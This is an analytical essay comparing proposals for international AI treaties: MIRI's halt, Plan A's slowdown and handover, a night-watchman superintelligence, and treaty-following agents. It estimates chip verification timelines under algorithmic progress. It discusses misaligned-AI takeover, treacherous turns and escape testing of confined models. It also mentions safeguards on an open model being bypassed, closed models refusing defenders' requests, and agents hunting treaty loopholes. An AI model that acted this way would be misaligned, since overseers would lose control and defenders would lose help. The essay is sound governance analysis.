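An agreement that bound open-weight developers would stop them from copying each new frontier model, but algorithms would continue to improve. In the invented treaty, 64,000 chips would need 90 days to reach the cap of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same model a thousandfold, 64 chips could train it in 90 days. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* prices an H100, a chip about as fast as those in the example, at $40,000. The 64 chips would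 cost about $2.6 million, which many universities and some criminal groups could afford.

Verification would start to fail well before that. Baker and colleagues' six layers might already miss the project once 2,000 chips were enough, which takes only a 32-fold fall. The time needed for any fall is:

years = ln(total fall) / ln(yearly fall)

The table applies this formula to three assumed rates.

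| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Until 2,000 chips are enough | Until 64 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's data on individual models show why the rate is hard to estimate. Epoch lists about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored slightly higher with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 86 times fewer. Grok 4 would have been illegal under the invented treaty, but Kimi K2.5, which was at least as capable, would have been far below the cap.

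This pair probably exaggerates how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 figure speculative, and xAI may have used more computing than it needed. Moonshot may also have saved computing through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies have relied on distillation, though several of them deny it. If an agreement stopped anyone from training stronger models, developers would have no new ones to distil.

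Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the performance of a given frontier model within a year. Tracking large clusters won't reveal who is running a copy on consumer hardware, so limits on training have to take effect before someone trains a dangerous model and publishes it.

### Setting the two timescales side by side

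Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology to monitor data centres under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Suppose it takes two, and an AI then decides 300 cases a year, as in the earlier example about promotion. By the end of year three, the AI would have the 300 clean cases it needs to issue rulings that people review, but it would not reach the 3,000 it needs to switch off a single site until the end of year 12.

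If the requirement fell threefold each year, monitoring would be ready about a year before 2,000 chips were enough, and the AI would qualify to issue rulings at about the time they became enough. If it fell sixfold, monitoring would be ready just as it began to lose its value. At all three rates, 64 chips would be enough by the time the AI earned the power to switch off a site. These dates exclude the time states need to negotiate, and the IAEA took four decades to move from its Statute to the Additional Protocol.

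States would have more time to build trust if the dangerous model initially needed more computing than the cap in the example. Each tenfold increase in the starting requirement adds 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, 1.3 years if it falls sixfold, and only seven months if it falls sixtyfold. States could also lower the cap as algorithms improved, though a lower cap would cover more harmless work and eventually more sites than inspectors could visit.

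If states started soon and algorithms improved at the slower rates, narrow verification could be useful in time, but a machine enforcer that had to earn each power through a clean record would probably come too late.

### The hidden 1.5 per cent

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how long an agreement could last if some chips stayed hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide, and the two countries could trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

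The state could use the hidden chips to break the treaty much sooner. If it had five million chips in total, the hidden 1.5 per cent would be 75,000, enough to reach the cap in 77 days at the speeds in the earlier example. The decade is therefore an estimate of how long the state would take to turn a small illegal project into a decisive one, while the chips inspectors could see had about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden ones.

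Suppose inspectors have located 98.5 per cent of chips, and a decisive system would take all the computing power they can see today. The hidden project, using the remaining chips, could build one once algorithms became 66 times as efficient. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled every year and 2.3 years if it grew sixfold. It would take ten years only if efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If inspectors had located only 90 per cent of the chips, the hidden project would need two years at the threefold rate.

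A hidden project might improve that slowly. Researchers find many improvements by running experiments on large clusters, which the project would not have, and the agreement might keep other people's discoveries from reaching it. It would also have to avoid exposure by defectors and foreign intelligence services for the whole decade. But a decisive system might need much less than all of today's visible computing power. The estimate of a decade depends at least as much on research being slow as on the chip count being accurate.

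Astral Codex Ten also suggests that a deal could last a few decades before academic hardware was enough to train a dangerous AI. If the computing power needed had to fall a thousandfold over 20 years to reach that point, it would fall by a factor of only about 1.4 each year. Plan A's designers would have to slow research a great deal to keep the decline that gradual, and Astral Codex Ten warns that stopping it entirely could require interventions that seem authoritarian.

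The count of chips is uncertain too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that they accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Governments with sales records and the right to visit sites would count chips far more accurately than researchers with public data, but the 98.5 per cent figure is still a forecast.

Finding a chip does not reveal who is using it, either. Tom's Hardware reports that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. Plan A would deal with this by moving the chips into data centres that both sides audit. The risky period is before the move, because a state that expected an agreement could rent as much computing power as possible while it was still available.

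Secret factories could make the hidden share grow, although Plan A assumes the two governments can control the supply of new chips. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in early 2025. A state that could build such a machine secretly might also equip a secret factory. But the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and journalists found out about it, so a production line would probably be harder to hide.

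A state would gain less by buying consumer chips, which nobody tracks. Astral Codex Ten explains that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for one H100, because slow connections and limited memory waste much of their combined power.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would make computing visible but gives them no procedure for making decisions, a problem that better counting would not solve. If inspectors located only 96 per cent of the chips, one side might conclude that its rival was cheating, while the other blamed lost sales records. Unless the two sides had agreed in advance who would settle the question, the count could lead to the kind of crisis it was meant to prevent.

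### What would buy time

Limits on chips seem to delay rivals by months. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that tighter rules on rented computing, together with better protection against distillation, could extend China's lag from the current three to six months to nine. The extra time is useful to defenders but short compared with the years that verification needs. Cutting off a rival's chip supply also gives the rival a stronger reason to build its own factories, which might be harder to inspect.

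Slowing research could achieve much more. If the computing needed fell threefold each year instead of sixfold, it would take another 2.4 years before 64 chips were enough. But a slowdown would be much harder to verify, because a better algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics. If governments made research on algorithms secret, they might hide results that inspectors need to decide how low to set the cap.

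Companies can also delay the release of a dangerous model or its weights. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open models.

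Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, Axios reported in August. Delays between announcing a model and publishing its weights have generally been getting longer. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, says the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business. A treaty can't rely on these delays, because a company may end them whenever publishing becomes profitable.

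A head start helps defenders only if they finish their repairs in time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a dramatic change in its search for security flaws over a few months to more capable models and better ways of running them. But Mozilla publishes some fixes for its Firefox browser before delivering them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies therefore need to deliver fixes faster as well as find more flaws.

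Preparing verification technology in advance looks like the most worthwhile step, since a state can begin without its rivals' consent and loses little if no treaty follows. If engineers finished the two years of work before states signed, monitoring could start at once. Even if the computing needed for dangerous capabilities fell sixfold each year, inspectors would then have almost two years before 2,000 chips were enough. States could also start their chip inventories early, while sales records are fresh and few chips are unaccounted for.

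Planted violations could also build the AI's record faster. With 3,000 independent test cases a year, the AI could qualify to switch off a site in one year instead of ten. But the extra cases would not reduce the chance of a treacherous turn.

### Whether diffusion is slower or less dangerous than feared

Benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model when it came out, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

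A capable model may also be only a small part of what an attacker needs. @IT reports the argument that anyone trying to make biological or nuclear weapons faces far higher practical barriers than someone attacking software. A downloaded model cannot supply enriched uranium or laboratory experience. Governments can still guard materials and equipment after a model has spread, so they have a second chance to prevent an attack, which they do not have with malware.

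The cost of running a model gives less protection. Kimi K3 is too large for most people to run on their own machines, but they can rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models.

Open models also help defenders. According to @IT, Hugging Face used one of Z.ai's open models to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, because closed models refused to help due to their safeguards. Defenders may stay ahead if they also have closed models that are several months more advanced than anything an attacker can download. Large software companies could probably manage this, but a hospital that installs updates once a year will be exposed however good the best defences are.

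The reassuring view is therefore more convincing for weapons that require rare materials than for cyberattacks, because open models with serious hacking ability are already public. A treaty has more time to address dangers that still require tens of thousands of chips or a well-equipped laboratory, because inspectors can look for those before any AI has earned the power to enforce compliance.

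## Choosing among the proposed sequences

Four published proposals order the steps towards an AI enforcer differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, would halt AI development first. Plan A would slow it down and give an AI power around 2040. Neyman's night watchman would take power as soon as states trusted it, and *Treaty-Following AI* would have no central enforcer. The proposals differ most on what states should do while nobody can verify alignment.

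### Halting first and building later

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI, would have states stop making AI more capable until researchers knew how to continue safely. The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that other powers could join. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The 10²⁴ limit is 1/200 of the cap in the invented treaty used earlier. It would rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models.

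Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the chip speeds in the earlier example, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of three each year, after five years the same 16 chips could train a model that matches today's 10²⁴-operation model in about a week.

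MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. It cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. According to the draft, states could enforce a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview those people and check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

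No AI receives authority during the halt. States have to trust their own inspectors and intelligence agencies from the first day, but they can put off trusting an AI for decades. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. A shared enforcer could emerge from that project, although the draft does not propose one.

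The halt also has to cover the whole world. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules on others, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A halt this long may not last. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, also discusses a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the project's members are sympathetic to Plan S but think the agreement would be unstable and hard to get support for. MIRI admits that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. It replies that a five-year pause might not be long enough, and that leaders can end a long halt early if alignment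 turns out to be easy. This is a good argument for planning a long halt, but it doesn't explain how governments would keep one going.

The draft also considers scrapping the chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. It rejects this option so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI. The drawback is that a state that left the agreement could start training almost at once.

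### A slowdown with a handover around 2040

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. When the plan came out in July 2026, one of its authors, Thomas Larsen, said it would spread the same development over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's account, the steps go in this order:

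1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones.
2. They move the chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, they raise the permitted level of AI capability together, at the same rate. Companies still train the models, and people everywhere can use them.
4. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put these AI systems to work on alignment.
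5. Around 2040, once they are very certain that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of catastrophe.
6. They allow superintelligence only with stronger proof, which might take until 2100.

According to *total research transparency would be nice*, the first step could be a crude stopgap deal that the two governments put together in a hurry and improve later.

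The fifth step is the handover. An American president or a Chinese leader would still decide ordinary policy, but the AI would refuse to launch missiles as part of a coup. Astral Codex Ten explains that the AI would also guard against cheating and the collapse of the deal, so it would effectively be a machine enforcer. Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, describe its long slowdown as a way of "keeping the whole thing reversible", but the plan can remain reversible only until the handover.

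Before 2040, states have to trust the security around the AI rather than the AI itself. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and staff would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models under tight control to test whether they could escape. States also have to trust the chip count. A comment in *additional research for plan a* gives the project's estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

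The handover needs a different kind of proof. A supplement to Plan A, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, requires an AI that not only isn't scheming but is also aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better in all these respects. The supplement is a rough draft about a company with a lead of one to 12 months, and says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome in that situation. Plan A would allow many more years, but one of its authors concedes in *ai 2040 plan a* that making AI competent enough at philosophy may still be very difficult.

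### Why Plan A could make a collapse worse

The most serious criticism of Plan A is that if the deal breaks down before the handover, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, could be far faster than it would have been in 2030. This is because states would hold back algorithms under the deal while building more and more chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world would have about 100 times its 2030 computing power by 2033, and about 10,000 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

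To prevent a collapse, Plan A relies on each country's power to destroy the other's data centres if it catches the other cheating. Forethought doubts that states could detect cheating and act on it within days, and doubts even more that they would want to. The fear of retaliation that stops a state from striking first with nuclear weapons would here discourage it from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy the punishing state's data centres in return.

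China would also come out of such an exchange relatively weaker. Plan A projects that in 2040 the United States will have 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent. Each will also keep older chips in a protected reserve, with the United States holding 80 per cent of the combined reserves and China 8 per cent. If only the reserves survived, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the United States' to a tenth. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the side that cheated could soon rebuild.

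Suppose this destruction would cost China 60 units, living under American dominance would cost it 40, and a misaligned superintelligence would cost it 100. Let d be the chance that an American breakout produces a misaligned superintelligence. China will punish the breakout only if:

100d + 40(1 − d) > 60

This requires d to be above one third. If new leaders in Beijing put d at 20 per cent, they would expect to lose 52 units by doing nothing and would not respond to the violation. The threat therefore works only while both governments remain very afraid of misaligned AI, and the deal may have to last through several changes of government.

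Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a cheating state without human approval. That would make the threat of attack believable, but it would also create an armed AI enforcer years before the handover, when the research meant to show that an AI can be trusted with weapons is unfinished.

Its other suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. States could add chips later if they needed them, whereas destroying valuable chips would be much harder. But better algorithms would probably leak to hidden projects, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that do not. Forethought only leans towards this alternative. It seems sensible to freeze chips first while nobody knows whether states would carry out the threat, because that choice is easier to reverse.

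*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls for a procedure for settling disputes, and an episode in the scenario shows why. In 2031 a Chinese company develops AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. A member of the Plan A team replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure. The critic answered that officials would hardly put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but the only evidence of a dangerous advance in AI might be the opinions of experts who disagree.

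The same critic objects to the surveillance. Almost all AI use would pass through monitored data centres. The plan guarantees full privacy only on a small pool of chips for consumers, one for every million it allows without that guarantee. The team member replied that the plan could work with a much larger private share and that surveillance would be worse if companies raced. Both may be true, but a government with access to everyone's conversations with AI would be slow to give it up.

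### A night watchman once alignment is solved

Neyman reverses the order in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The powers are in a race to superintelligence that could end in war, and they build the watchman jointly once researchers know how to make AI trustworthy. Neyman imagines a world that goes from human control to superintelligence within a year or two, so states would have to do most of the joint building in that time.

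Besides stopping invasions, the watchman would prevent extortion in negotiations between states, early claims to other parts of the galaxy, and AI-enforced dictatorships that could never be removed. These duties would make the written specification harder to agree on and to test, because telling extortion from hard bargaining takes much more judgement than noticing an army at a border.

States would have to trust the watchman completely from the start, without years of reviewed rulings to judge it by. If it turned out to have the wrong aims, it would be strong enough to resist removal. Neyman hopes for very strong transparency during training but thinks it is reasonable to expect something about half as good.

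One commenter on Neyman's post doubts that commitment is the real obstacle. The commenter argues that states could already threaten to punish a breach with nuclear weapons, and that they make few such promises because they don't know what they want to commit to. Neyman anticipates part of this objection by comparing the watchman with the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and representation but compromised because they badly wanted a union. The precedent is awkward because the dispute over slavery ended in a civil war some seven decades later.

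A bigger difficulty is that Neyman's plan starts with the aligned, trusted AI that the other plans hope to end with. MIRI argues that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. If AI advances more gradually and people don't fully trust it, Neyman suggests a conventional treaty under which the major powers build stronger AI step by step and verify each other's training. That is close to the first half of Plan A.

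### National agents that refuse to breach a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* starts from AI agents that states will probably use anyway, in trade, logistics, intelligence and the armed forces. An agent ordered to break into a rival's power grid, for example, would check the treaty its government had signed and refuse. The treaty might also forbid agents to support coups or to carry out AI research too fast for people to control.

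Companies already use similar methods to train models to follow a written constitution. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, has marketed a military model whose training data includes the laws of war. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes holding each state responsible for what its agents do, without making the agents legal persons, so a state could not blame a breach on its software.

States could begin with a narrow treaty without giving any machine power over a government, but they would have to trust one another's agents to read the text honestly. An agent that serves its government loyally within the rules has a reason to look for loopholes, which *Treaty-Following AI* itself lists among the main threats to AI treaties.

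A state that wants to cheat can also use a human hacker or an agent without the restraint. Suppose a state runs 100,000 agents, ten of which ignore the treaty. Inspectors who test 1,000 agents at random have only about a 10 per cent chance of testing any of the ten, and they may never learn about undeclared agents.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues in reply that states often fail to cooperate because they cannot make believable promises, and that improving this ability is easier than changing what states want. The paper says its conclusions depend on solving the remaining technical, legal and political problems, and it leaves out agents that private companies deploy. Its reply is fair if states mostly want to keep the treaty and fear breaking it by accident, but the approach gives little protection against a government that has decided to break the treaty.

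### The four sequences compared

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Night watchman | Treaty-following agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Confidence-building, followed by limits on training and research | Joint control of AI chips | Solving alignment | A treaty written for agents to follow |
| Proof needed before power is granted | Years of success in alignment research and agreement among experts | Secure confinement at first, then near certainty about alignment | Alignment, and training free of backdoors | Evidence that agents understand and obey the text |
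| Who can stop the system | Governments, since no AI is in charge | The United States or China until about 2040, then perhaps nobody | The major powers, by consensus | Each state, for its own agents |
| Time required | Possibly decades | A decade or more | However long alignment takes, then perhaps a year or two | Little for a narrow treaty, unknown for a broad one |
| Result if alignment is never verified | The halt continues for as long as states can enforce it | No handover, and far more chips than at the start | Nobody builds it, or somebody gambles | States cannot rely on it when the stakes are high |

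### If alignment comes late and capabilities spread slowly

Suppose researchers learn to verify alignment 20 years after states sign an agreement. Suppose a dangerous model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations at first, and that number falls by a factor of only 1.4 a year. After 20 years, the model would need about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which 16 hidden chips could perform in 14 months. MIRI's halt could therefore last just long enough.

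The halt would also have to survive five American presidential elections. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START together lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt that gives companies and voters little in return may fare more like the Iran deal. MIRI's draft tries to reduce the pressure to end the halt by letting people keep today's AI and exempting useful specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

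Plan A would gain support more easily, because people would get better AI and rapid economic growth while they waited. But its handover would slip from 2040 to about 2050, and every extra year of chip production would make a collapse more dangerous. The plan could survive this delay if the two governments stopped adding chips once they realised that verification would be late, and if they remained afraid of misaligned AI for two decades.

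The night watchman cannot keep the peace for 20 years before it exists, so it could work only as the last step of another plan. After a long halt or slowdown, states would know where each other's data centres were and would have practised inspecting them. They could then spend several years building the watchman together, without the panic that Neyman assumes.

During the wait, treaty-following agents could keep official AI systems from hacking a rival's infrastructure or evading export controls, while human inspectors looked for hidden chips. The agents would not be enough on their own in this case, because nothing in the scheme stops a government from training a dangerous model in secret.

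The best sequence seems to be for humans to enforce limits first, and for states to build an enforcer jointly later if they still want one. Those limits could be a halt or a slowdown, and the choice depends more on politics than on AI. A halt is safer if governments can sustain it, but if they would soon abandon it, a slowdown is better.

### If alignment stays unproven and capabilities spread fast

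Suppose that nobody ever verifies alignment and that the computing needed to train the same dangerous model falls sixfold each year. After five years, 16 chips could train it in about a month and a half. Inspectors could hardly find every group of 16 chips, and no AI would be trustworthy enough to help enforce the treaty.

Only MIRI's halt addresses this problem, because its ban on research is meant to slow the spread itself. If the ban reduced the yearly fall in the computation needed for the training run from sixfold to twofold, 16 chips would still need about 31 years to complete the run after five years. If the ban didn't work, the limits on chips would also fail.

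Even a successful ban could leave the two main parties suspicious of each other. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories to stop discoveries from spreading. Another asked what would happen if those officials learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then use it secretly. The first commenter replied mainly that any delay is worth having, which is true but does not make the agreement stable.

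Plan A does badly in this case. It would limit some algorithms but also require companies to publish their research, and Forethought warns that a cheater could quickly use the forbidden methods. Kokotajlo defends publication, arguing that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. That is a real benefit while states still control most computing power, but not once 16 chips are enough.

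Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people who work with AI systems on alignment are likely to settle on wrong answers and carry on when they should give up on current methods. Governments might then go ahead with the handover planned for around 2040, believing a false proof. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown. A member of the Plan A team says a shutdown might be the better plan. The switch would be easiest early on, before states had built 100 times as many chips and come to depend on them.

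The night watchman would never get started, but a state that feared an imminent attack might build one anyway and claim it was aligned. Treaty-following agents would fail too, because states could not confirm that the agents would obey under pressure, and anyone could download an open-weight model and train it to ignore treaties.

No route to a machine enforcer works in this case. An early halt under human control might work, but only if the research ban held. A government that thinks this case likely should focus on limits that people can enforce and on defences against the capabilities that spread anyway.

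### How far states and companies had gone by late 2026

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, as Anthropic had promised to do at its own company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

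These steps fit best with the confidence-building and transparency measures that open MIRI's sequence. The incident channel could stop a country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The evaluators might find problems that a company missed, but their presence in an American laboratory will not reassure China unless China trusts them. The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it when a rival pulls ahead. None of the three steps limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres, both of which MIRI's halt and Plan A require.

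Plan A does not expect its main deal soon either. According to thezvi, it predicts that AI will dominate the 2028 American presidential election and that the winner will adopt a bold plan in 2029. If algorithms keep improving, two years of waiting would cut the computing needed for a dangerous model ninefold at the threefold yearly rate, and 36-fold at the sixfold rate.
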